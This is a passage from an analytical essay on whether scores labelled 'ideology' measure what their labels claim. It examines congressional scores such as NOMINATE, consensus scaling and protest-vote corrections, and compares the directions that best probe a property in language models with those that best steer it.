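Tausanovitch and Warshaw then tested how well each score predicted House votes from 2001 to 2012, compared with party alone. Survey ratings eliminated 8.4 per cent of the errors made when predicting from party, and Twitter scores eliminated 7.8 per cent, though both were available for only one Congress. These improvements were at best 56 per cent as large as DW-NOMINATE's. The other scores often gave almost no improvement, and some predicted votes worse than party alone.

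DW-NOMINATE has an unfair advantage in predicting votes, because Poole and Rosenthal's method computes it from those same votes. The results for newcomers avoid that problem. Within a party, no score from before a candidate's first term in the House explained more than about a third of the variation in later DW-NOMINATE scores. Scores from state legislatures predicted individual votes reasonably well, but they are also computed from roll-call votes, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method.

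### Could the roll-call score be the one at fault?

Critics of the ideological reading have used these results against NOMINATE. An essay from the R Street Institute raises the question of why so many measures give such a jumbled picture if members have fixed ideological commitments. It also reports a reply by Boris Shor, who helped create the state-legislature scores. Shor points out that Tausanovitch and Warshaw were asking how well measures from outside Congress predict votes inside it. He would use roll-call measures to describe polarisation in the chamber. In response, Philip Wallach questioned whether polarisation in the chamber is what we want to describe.

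Shor's reply is sound if the label is "voting position in this chamber", but it doesn't support the label "ideology", because a politician's ideology should also show up in what they say and whom they attract.

Another reply is that roll-call scores misplace some members. In *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, Fowler and Lewis (2026) find that roll-call scores correlate more strongly with other measures once they are corrected for protest votes. Some of the apparent error in the other measures is therefore error in the roll-call scores. But errors in roll-call scores can't explain the averages of 0.57 and 0.42, because none of the six scores behind those averages uses votes in Congress. Fowler and Lewis also expect the correction to make only a modest difference in most applications.

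### Building a consensus score

When measures disagree, researchers can try to extract what they share. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) does this for House candidates from 2016 to 2024. It combines NOMINATE, three versions of the campaign-finance score, and a score that infers positions from the words in candidates' online platforms.

Their method, consensus multidimensional scaling, compares distances between candidates instead of the scores themselves. For each source s, it computes the distance D between every pair of candidates i and j. It then looks for one set of positions z, and one stretching factor w for each source, that make this sum as small as possible:

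Σ over s and pairs (i, j) of (Dᵢⱼ⁽ˢ⁾ − wₛ|zᵢ − zⱼ|)².

In this one-dimensional version, reversing or shifting a source's scores leaves the distances between candidates unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of direction and zero point can't affect the result. If a source is missing either candidate in a pair, the sum skips that pair for that source. Meisels and colleagues could therefore include any candidate who appeared in at least two of the three kinds of data, which gave them 5,389 observations, each for one candidate in one election year.

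The sources again agree well overall and poorly within parties. Among Democrats, campaign-finance scores correlate at 0.017 with NOMINATE and slightly negatively with platform-based scores, but at nearly 0.2 with the consensus score. Meisels and colleagues present this as a sign that the method recovers a relationship that comparing the separate measures doesn't reveal.

I would give that figure little weight, because the campaign-finance scores are one of the inputs to the consensus score. If you average three uncorrelated measures with equal variances, the average correlates at 0.58 with each of them. The consensus score isn't a simple average, but I would still expect it to correlate somewhat with its inputs. A fairer test would compute the consensus from only the other sources, then correlate it with the campaign-finance scores.

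The consensus score is more useful for exposing quirks in individual measures. Members with extreme NOMINATE scores vote with their party more often, but both quantities come from the same votes. Among Democrats, a NOMINATE score one standard deviation more conservative goes with a rise of 0.727 in the log of the share of votes cast against the party. With the consensus score, the rise is 0.673. The difference is small, but the consensus score is partly based on NOMINATE. In a smaller sample of Democrats with all three kinds of score, the rise is 0.729 for NOMINATE, 0.211 for platforms and 0.036 for campaign finance.

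The fundraising results are more worrying because the sign of the relationship depends on the sample and the score. Across all the Democrats in the study, more conservative campaign-finance scores go with more donors (coefficient 0.839), but among those who have all three scores, they go with fewer (−0.811). The larger sample includes many challengers, who usually have fewer donors than incumbents and much more extreme campaign-finance scores, so the score seems to reflect a candidate's status as a challenger or incumbent as well as any political position. The consensus score has a coefficient of −0.373 in the larger sample, the opposite sign to the campaign-finance score for the same candidates.

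Meisels and colleagues allow that the shared component may be sincere belief, strategic positioning or partisan strength, and they don't call it ideology. Agreement can therefore show that several measures have something in common without showing what it is. They also point out that there is rarely a true ideal point to check against, so a source that departs from the consensus isn't necessarily wrong.

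### Why two correct directions can point different ways

Interpretability researchers often compare directions by the angle between them. This can suggest a disagreement where there is none, because a vector that detects a property may not point in the direction in which the property changes the data.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The filter, (1, −1), gives both sensors equally large weights, but the pattern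 is (1, 0) because only the first sensor records the signal. A surgeon who used the filter weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

Their next example has two classes with means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and the same covariance matrix within each class:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The classes differ on average only in the first coordinate, so the pattern, which is also the mean difference, points along (1, 0). The best linear classifier is Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference, which points along (1, 2). It gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first, although the second carries no information about the class by itself. This weight cancels noise that the two coordinates share, which raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92.

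An analyst can get from the filter back to the pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of all the data, including the gap between the classes. With equal classes, that gap adds 2.25 to the first entry of the matrix, making it 3.27. The product is

(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0),

which points along (1, 0), as it should. The filter and the pattern are 63 degrees apart, yet both are correct answers to different questions. A probe works as a filter, while a mean-difference direction is a pattern.

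### Comparing the best probe with the best steering direction

If a pattern shows how a property moves the hidden state, it is a natural choice for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested whether the direction that best detects a property also changes the model's behaviour most. It tested two properties, the truth of answers to questions about common misconceptions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

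Earlier studies had compared a probe with a mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead built a continuous family of directions between the two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes full use of the covariance, and as λ grows the direction turns towards the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance within the classes per coordinate. In Haufe's second example, τ is 0.585. The direction is (1, 2) at λ = 0, about (1, 0.41) at τ and (1, 0.05) at 10τ, and it approaches (1, 0) after that.

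Real hidden states have more coordinates than the number of texts used to estimate Σ, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the direction at small λ isn't exactly the optimal classifier. The results also concern this family of directions, not probes trained by logistic regression.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a direction as a probe by measuring its AUROC on held-out texts. They tested it for steering by measuring how much steering increased the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one or, for sentiment, how much it shifted the model from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

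A strong push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so they compared directions at a fixed side effect. For each direction, they read off the steering effect at the strength that changed next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. No direction could then win just by disturbing the model more, at least on neutral text. The last two columns of this table give the steering effect at λ = τ, with 1 meaning as strong as the mean difference:

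| Property | Model | Best AUROC | Probes best at | Steers best at | Steering at τ | Steering at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
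| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six rows, the directions that steer best are closer to the mean difference than the directions that probe best are. For truth, the best probe steers weakly. For sentiment, it steers about as well as the mean difference, but directions between the two steer better than either.

The last column comes from a check in which the probe and the steering experiment used the same kind of text. In the main experiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review to measure sentiment, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24. With matched texts, directions near the best probe steered sentiment much less well, so their earlier success was largely due to the mismatch. Gemma's 1.30 for truth arose instead because removing an instruction from the prompt weakened the mean difference. The best probing and best steering regions remained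 separate in all six cases.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and property. In 59, the best steering region lay further towards the mean difference. The exception was truth at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. Each region includes every direction that the data can't distinguish from the best one. In 55 of the 59 cases, the two regions had no direction in common. In the other four they overlapped, so one direction could have been a good choice for both jobs. The result is very consistent, although the sweep used only six directions per combination, and the 60 combinations are far from independent because they come from neighbouring layers of three models.

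A simple rule predicts most of the pattern. If only the part of the push along the mean difference matters, a direction's relative effect should equal its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much larger a push along that direction can be for the same side effect. At the probe end of the family, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46 and the push can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the rule predicts a weaker effect than the mean difference has. Across the family, the rule's predictions correlate at 0.91 or more with the measured effects in every case. The rule underestimates the effect of some intermediate directions for sentiment, so something besides the mean difference also contributes to steering there.

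The difference between detecting a property and steering it is clearest in Gemma. Its mean-difference direction barely detects either property, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truth and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering along it works. A researcher who judged how well this direction steers by how well it detects, or the reverse, would be wrong.

### Agreement between vectors, effects and scores

The cosine between two vectors is the easiest comparison to make, but the least informative about a label. In Haufe's second example, the filter and the pattern have a cosine of 0.45, but the scores they produce correlate at 0.90 overall and 0.64 within each class. The within-class correlation is the better measure of agreement here, because the cosine understates it and the overall correlation, as with the two parties, overstates it.

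A high cosine can be just as misleading. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. But if the coordinates are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 100, the second coordinate dominates both scores with opposite signs, and the scores correlate at −0.98. This is a practical concern for language models that have a few enormous coordinates.

Sadeghi and Becker found sentiment directions that had similar effects on a model despite pointing in very different directions. They used linear maps learned from neutral text to carry sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. One of the carried directions had a cosine of −0.17 with Gemma's own mean difference, and the other had a cosine of −0.02. Both still steered Gemma the right way, with about 70 per cent of the effect of its own direction. Most of Gemma's mean difference seems to consist of components unrelated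 to sentiment, so a direction could differ greatly from it and still steer sentiment.

Agreement in effects is better evidence than a cosine, but for the narrower claim that two directions can move the same behaviour. It is weaker evidence that either score measures the property in the label. The two kinds of agreement also differed when directions were transferred between models. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons, or 9 of 12 on a scale that allows for AUROC levelling off near 1.

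The most relevant evidence for a score's label is agreement, on new cases within each class, between methods that don't make the same mistakes. A probe and a mean difference computed from the same labelled texts don't meet this condition, because both can pick up an accidental difference between the true and false texts, such as length. Independent evidence could come from texts that someone else collected and labelled for the same property, or from a measure that doesn't use activations.

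Sadeghi and Becker made a comparison of the second kind for a property they call "unknown". They gave each model 4,000 factual questions, collected six answers to each, and built a probe to pick out the questions with no correct answer among the six. They compared the probe with entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are for the first word of its answer. Across all questions, the probe did better than entropy in Llama and Gemma and about as well in Qwen.

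They then looked only at questions for which all six answers failed and the model's main answer was wrong. Some of these errors were uncertain, meaning the model rarely repeated its answer, and others were confident. Entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. The probe may have done worse because of its training labels. The model had declined to answer between 68 and 92 per cent of the "unknown" questions, so "will decline to answer" describes much of what the direction separates at least as well as "unknown" does.

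## Does it measure the label or something that travels with it?

Tests of discriminant validity are designed to detect labelling mistakes like the one that may affect the probe for "unknown" questions. The researcher names a rival construct, works out how well it alone would do on the same test, and then looks for cases where the two constructs predict different results.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to detect the mistake. Klein (2026) proves this in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 for texts that have the property and 0 for the rest, and define N the same way for the rival. A score equal to T ranks every text with the property above every text without it. So does T + 0.5N, which is at least 1 for the first group and at most 0.5 for the second. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when N changes and T doesn't.

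### Probes trained on NOMINATE scores

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) combine research on voting with research on language models in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. Their study covers everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) plus the president, 552 politicians in total. They asked a model for a statement by each politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The prompt doesn't mention party or votes, so the name is the only information it gives about the politician.

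Kim and colleagues used three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For each of a model's 1,024 heads, the researchers trained a separate linear probe to predict the politician's first-dimension DW-NOMINATE score. They trained on half of the politicians, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. They evaluated the probes with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true scores. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Non-linear probes did about equally well.

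The same probes, without retraining, also ranked 400 American news outlets. Their predictions, averaged over the 32 best heads, correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels score individual articles. Kim and colleagues then had the models write about nine policy issues and steered them by adding multiples of the probe weights. GPT-4o rated the slant of each text, and its ratings correlated with the steering strength at 0.61 for Llama-2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. On gun control and climate change, steering to the left made the texts much longer. Kim and colleagues conclude that language models have a linear representation of American political ideology.

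### What party alone would score

The most obvious alternative to the label is party membership. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) scaled the votes of 1,327 members from the ten Congresses since 2007 and found the two parties nearly separable on the first dimension. As a benchmark, suppose the parties are equally large and don't overlap at all.

Rank the members from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. The ranks are evenly spread, so their variance is 1/12. Democrats fill the lower half, with a mean of 1/4, and Republicans fill the upper half, with a mean of 3/4. The variance between the two means is (1/4)², or 1/16. Now take a score that is 0 for every Democrat and 1 for every Republican. Its correlation with the true ranks is the square root of the share of variance that lies between the parties:

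√((1/16) / (1/12)) = √3/2 ≈ 0.866.

The correlation hardly changes if the parties are slightly unequal in size. If one party has a share p of the members, the correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.866 for an even split and 0.862 for a split of 55 to 45.

A list of party memberships would therefore do at least as well as the best head in any of the three models, so we can't tell from the headline figures whether the probes detect ideology or party.

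It doesn't follow that the probes detect only party. In a party list, all Democrats are tied, and the Spearman correlation gives each of them the party's middle rank. A probe gives every politician a different number, so if it has no information beyond party, it puts the members of each party in a random order, and this lowers the correlation. For a score that separates the parties perfectly and has a rank correlation of r with the true order inside each party, the total is

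ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r,

because three quarters of the variance in ranks lies between the parties and one quarter within them. A random order within parties gives 0.75. Solving for r gives the order within parties that each result implies:

| Model | Best head | Implied r | Average of 32 heads | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.870 | 0.48 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.38 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
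| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.44 | 0.885 | 0.54 |

If a probe puts some politicians in the wrong party, r has to be higher to reach the same total. However, picking the best of 1,024 heads slightly inflates the result. On balance, the probes probably order the members of each party better than chance.

What that order reflects is still open. A model could represent how fiercely partisan each politician is, with the members who often cross party lines in the middle, and this would also correlate with NOMINATE inside both parties. (NOMINATE itself misplaces some members, which limits how high r can go.)

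### Controls that leave the rival in place

In one of several controls, Kim and colleagues shuffled the NOMINATE scores at random among the politicians. The best correlations fell to about 0.15, roughly what the best of 1,024 heads would reach by chance. The idea behind this control goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), in which John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word an arbitrary label, trained a second probe on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels too, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

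The shuffled scores show that the probes can't fit just any list of numbers. But shuffling breaks the scores' link to party as well as to ideology, so a probe that detected only party would also fail to fit the shuffled scores.

The other controls transform each score y before training. Cubing keeps the order of the politicians, while sin(10y) scrambles it. The probes did worse on both, as one would expect if they track the original scale. A bare party label would do worse too. Suppose, for illustration, that Democrats' scores follow a bell curve around −0.4 and Republicans' around 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.13. The table compares the share of variance that the best probes explained with the share that party alone explains in this example:

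| Target | Probes | Party alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.82–0.83 | 0.92 |
| Cubed | 0.60–0.63 | 0.61 |
| sin(10y) | 0.26–0.30 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled | 0.01–0.03 | 0 |

The match for sin(10y) depends on the assumed means and spread, but the pattern in these controls is clearly no evidence against party.

A better control would shuffle the scores only within each party. This preserves the scores' relationship to party and breaks their relationship to anything else. A probe trained on the shuffled scores should reach about 0.75 at best, and the real probe's lead over it would measure how much the real probe has learned about differences within parties.

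The results from outside the United States are harder to explain by party membership. Kim and colleagues applied the Llama-2 probes to 411 political parties around the world and compared the predictions with left–right positions from the Manifesto Project. The correlation was 0.53 overall, 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries. None of these parties is Democratic or Republican, so the probes must detect something broader than membership of either, though it could still be resemblance to one of them. The correlations for individual countries are also imprecise because each country has few parties.

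The most direct check is to compute the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans, but Kim and colleagues don't report this. Others have done it for scores based on a model's written answers instead of its activations. Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, used ChatGPT to compare senators in pairs and turned its choices into a scale. The scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, prompted GPT-3.5 to rate senators and, separately, to rate their tweets. The two sets of ratings agreed closely among Democrats, but not among Republicans until the researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning before rating a tweet.

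### A direction trained on party labels

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) avoids the question of ideology by training a probe on party. The data are 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with the author's party. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe's direction separates the two parties' tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. The mean-difference direction at the same layer reaches only 0.715.

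Tam interprets this gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. A simpler possibility is that the probe cancels variation within each party that the mean difference does not. If the scores are normally distributed, the two AUROCs correspond to party means 0.8 and 2.3 standard deviations apart. A probe could increase the separation that much by cancelling about 87 per cent of the variance within each party, even if partisanship had only one dimension.

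"Party" is a safer label here than "ideology", because it describes how Tam sorted the tweets. But Tam grants that the direction is whatever separates Republican from Democratic tweets, and the two sets differ in many ways.

Who wrote the tweets is one thing that travels with the party label. If the same member's tweets appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can learn that member's habits. Tam gives Senator Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" tweets, posted every December, as an example of tweets with no partisan signal. A probe trained on one year's greeting could still classify the next year's as Republican. Keeping each member's tweets in a single fold would prevent this, but Tam doesn't describe doing so in the five-fold cross-validation.

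Topic is another possible explanation for a feature that appears to measure party. One of the strongest Republican features in Tam's sparse autoencoder responds to attacks on the Biden administration over taxes, immigration and energy. Such tweets are a sign of being in opposition as well as of being a Republican. The data also cover Donald Trump's first presidency, so a researcher could train a probe on tweets from those years and test it on tweets from Joe Biden's presidency. A probe that detected opposition to the president would then mistake Republicans for Democrats and Democrats for Republicans.

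Style also affects the scores, as Tam found in a follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask* (2026). Tam gave the same model 84 sentence openings, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is", and scored its hidden states along the party direction. Nearly all of the scores were on the Republican side, although the text the model then wrote was balanced. The scores averaged 0.169, whereas Republican tweets had averaged only 0.080.

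Tam used the sparse autoencoder to split the average score into parts. A constant that the autoencoder adds to every text supplied 68 per cent, features supplied 24 per cent, and the rest was reconstruction error. A single feature accounted for 79.4 per cent of the features' net contribution. The tweets that activated it most covered topics from Hamas to fentanyl, but they shared a format: numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Of the 20 tweets Tam counted, 18 were Republican. The model's own answers tend to have this format too, so they score as Republican without taking a Republican position.

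This is good evidence that style affects the score, but the 79.4 per cent makes the effect sound larger than it is. Features that push to the right add 0.232 and those that push to the left subtract 0.191, and the percentage is a share of the small difference between them. The format feature adds about 0.03 to an average score of 0.169. Tam traces the much larger constant, 0.114, to the average congressional tweet. But that average must lie between the two party means, −0.086 and 0.080, so it can't fully explain the constant unless the two sets of scores have different zero points. Most of the apparent Republican lean is therefore unexplained, and a positive score on a new kind of text isn't evidence of a Republican position.

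### Splitting left and right into four axes

"Left" and "right" may combine several constructs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, split them into four axes: equality against markets, global against national interests, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each. Unlike Tam's tweets, the two statements in each pair concern the same event, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels most of what they share because of the topic.

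At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the direction for economic equality (counted as left) had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority (counted as right). At layer 28 the cosine was −0.17. Hu and colleagues describe the early layers as confusing the concepts and credit their method with disentangling them.

But the same method produced both figures, so the change must come from the model's layers. In the early layers, the hidden states of left and right statements also nearly overlap. The 0.85 may therefore reflect some general difference between the two statements in each of GPT-4o's pairs that has little to do with politics.

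The low cosine at layer 28 could also be due to the axes covering different topics. The economic statements are about jobs, taxes and banking, and the civil ones are about subjects such as guns, abortion and voting rights. The two directions could be nearly perpendicular just because people use different words to argue about taxes than about guns. To rule this out, the researchers would have to write statements for several axes about the same headline. For example, they could write statements about whether a proposed state-run identity card is good or bad for equality, and others about whether it is good or bad for liberty.

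Hu and colleagues also tested their probes on statements from other sources. The probes for separate axes stayed accurate, while a probe trained on a general left-right label became less accurate. This favours the finer labels, though some of the new statements came from the 8values political quiz, which also supplied the axis definitions.

### Logical validity and plausibility

Directions for nonpolitical concepts can be just as hard to tell apart. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. People and language models often judge such arguments by whether the conclusion is believable.

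*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studied this with 1,280 short arguments, some valid and some invalid, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61 per cent of those with an implausible one.

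The researchers computed a mean-difference direction for validity from the model's judgements of validity, and one for plausibility from its judgements of whether single statements were true. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine between the two was 0.48 to 0.64. As controls, they computed directions for harmless against harmful requests and for which of two terms is more general. The cosines between these controls and the validity direction were between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction also reversed most of the model's judgements of validity, and adding or subtracting the validity direction reversed most of its judgements of truth.

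Part of this alignment could arise because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones. Judging by the model's accuracy on each type of argument, about 70 per cent of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35 per cent of those it called invalid. This grouping therefore builds some plausibility into the difference between the two averages.

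But sorting can't explain all of the alignment between the two directions. When Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning first, plausibility hardly affected its answers, and plausible conclusions made up about half of each group, yet the directions were still about as closely aligned.

Both directions may also represent the model being about to give a favourable verdict. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable, and the hidden states come from the last token before the verdict. This would make the two directions similar and let each reverse the other's judgements. The low cosine for "harmless", which is also favourable, is some evidence against this. A stronger test would have the model answer "A" or "B" and vary what the letters mean between prompts.

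### Changing only the rival

When researchers can edit the texts, they can change the rival, leave the property alone, and see how far the score moves. Klein did this for four pairs of properties and rivals in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training texts, the property and the rival agreed 90 per cent of the time. For each pair, Klein trained 70 probes and similar directions and picked out those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. The shifts in this table are fractions of the gap between the average scores of the two classes:

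| Property | Rival | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In the worst case, rewriting only what a restaurant review said about the food moved the "service" score 83 per cent of the way from one class to the other. In three of the four pairs, equally accurate directions differed several-fold in how far their scores moved. Replacing neutral words with synonyms barely moved the scores, so editing in general doesn't explain the shifts. The edits were imperfect, though. Klein used two language models to filter out those that changed anything else, and they rejected more than half of the restaurant edits.

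The last two rows use the same kind of product review. In ordinary reviews, the first person is about equally common in positive and negative ones, while negation is twice as common in negative ones. But when Klein made both equally common in the negative training texts, the probes absorbed the first person at least as much as negation. A rival therefore only has to be related to the property in the training set, not in the world. With balanced training texts, most of the systematic shift disappeared, although some remained for food and service.

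If balanced texts aren't available, researchers can try to remove the rival from the activations. They estimate a direction u for it, scaled to length 1, and replace each hidden state h with h − (h·u)u before training the probe. In Qwen, this reduced the shift from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.07 for the first person, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removal works less well when the rival's direction overlaps with the label's. If their cosine is c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. The directions for food and service had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so removing food would leave between 56 and 76 per cent of the service direction's length.

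Researchers can also test each probe on every other concept in the study. Mueller, Lee and colleagues did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) and found that each probe was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. Valid labels should produce this pattern, but the test is only demanding if the concepts occur together in the training texts, and it can't show that a probe is measuring a concept the study left out.

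Klein's easiest check to run measures how well a probe does on cases where the property and the rival differ, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. It needs no edited texts. Choosing probes by this measure reduced their dependence on the rival in the three pairs where it had been substantial, and lowered AUROC by about 0.01 at most.

Conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans can show whether a probe tracks ideology or party, but the 116th Congress had hardly any. The Senate of 1967 and 1968 had plenty. Hill, the Alabama Democrat, voted with the Republican Fannin more often than he voted with President Johnson's positions. Researchers could train a probe on current members and apply it to that Senate, after checking that the model can describe the older senators' records. If the probe placed Hill close to Johnson, it would be tracking party.

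## Where does a label that works on average break down?

Testing a probe on the Senate of 1967 and 1968 makes sense only if its score means the same thing then as now. A score can lose its meaning in a new period or context. Even within a single Congress, it can be wrong for a few members while working well for nearly everyone else.

### Why NOMINATE placed the Squad among the moderates

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who entered the House in 2019, belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America and supports abolishing ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But her first-dimension NOMINATE score placed her to the right of most Democrats who entered with her. Jeff Lewis, a political scientist who works on the scores, explained why in an analysis for Voteview, the website that publishes them.

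The cause was a handful of votes on which she opposed nearly all other Democrats. On one spending bill in early 2019, she was the only Democrat to vote nay, and only ten Republicans voted yea. Observers of Congress recognised these as protest votes, but the statistical model has no category for them. When many liberal Democrats join the Republicans against a bill, the vote is a poor guide to who is liberal under the fitted model, so it hardly affects anyone's estimated position. But when only one Democrat does so, the vote still separates the parties almost perfectly, and the model shifts that member's estimated position strongly towards the Republicans.

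Hundreds of votes with other liberals do little to move the member's estimated position back toward the liberal end, because moderate Democrats voted the same way. If the chance of a yea on party-line votes is F(−10x), where F is the logistic function, a Democrat at −1 votes yea with probability 0.99995 and one at −0.4 with probability 0.982. A nay is 396 times as likely from the Democrat at −0.4, while a yea is only 1.018 times as likely from the one at −1, so it takes about 330 loyal votes to cancel one protest vote. Fewer votes would be needed if they split liberal Democrats from moderate ones, but the House had held few votes of that kind.

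Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib, two of Ocasio-Cortez's allies in the group known as the Squad, were at first among the three most liberal new Democrats. Lewis's follow-up, *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, reports that these four were the only Democrats to vote with the Republicans on an emergency funding bill during the 2019 border crisis, and that the scores of Omar, Pressley and Tlaib moved towards Ocasio-Cortez's. Lewis expected all four to drift back to the left as the House held more votes that divided progressives from other Democrats. But in a ranking dated January 2026, Ocasio-Cortez was still only 29th of the 58 new Democrats with scores, Omar was 33rd and Tlaib 34th.

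### Voting the same way for opposite reasons

In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery trace the error to the assumption of monotonicity, which says that moving a member to the left either always raises or always lowers the chance that they support a given bill. In February 2019, the House passed a bill to avoid a government shutdown by 300 votes to 128. Conservative Republicans opposed it because it had no money for a border wall, and Ocasio-Cortez and her allies opposed it because it did too little to cut spending on immigration detention. No single cut on a left-right line can separate both groups from the members in the middle.

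Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use an unfolding model, which psychologists developed for surveys. It splits each nay into two unobserved responses, "nay from the left" and "nay from the right", and adds their probabilities. For a yes-or-no vote, the formula simplifies to

P(yea) / P(nay) = k / (e^(αd) + e^(−αd) − 1).

Here d is the distance between the member and the position where support peaks, α sets how fast support falls with distance, and k is the odds of a yea at the peak. With α = 2 and k = 55, the chance of a yea is 0.98 at the peak, 0.51 two units away on either side and 0.12 three units away. A nay can therefore come from a member at either end of the scale, and the member's other votes indicate which end is more likely. If the peak lies beyond the last member on one side, the curve only rises or only falls across the actual members. The model therefore reproduces the standard model's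 scores when the two ends don't vote together. On votes simulated from the standard model, the two models' scores correlated at 0.997.

The same problem affects scores for judges. In about a quarter of the Supreme Court cases that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery studied, justices from both ends of the ideological scale voted together. In a 2015 case about Maryland's income tax, the conservatives Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented along with the liberals Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan. The standard model gives every justice nearly the same probability of dissenting in this case, as if ideology had nothing to do with how they voted.

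The unfolding model classified the Squad's votes better than NOMINATE did, even when NOMINATE had a second dimension to help explain such alliances. NOMINATE classified 96.5 per cent of the votes correctly with one dimension and 97.0 per cent with two, while the unfolding model classified 98.1 per cent correctly. A second dimension also needn't mislead the unfolding model. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated two-dimensional voting, the model's scores correlated at 0.99 with NOMINATE's first dimension, though they grant that one could construct cases in which a second dimension would mislead it.

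Fowler and Lewis repair the scores in a different way. They give each member of the majority party a personal probability ρ of casting a protest vote, which applies only when at least 90 per cent of the party votes yea. On those votes,

P(yea) = (1 − ρ)F(bx − a)

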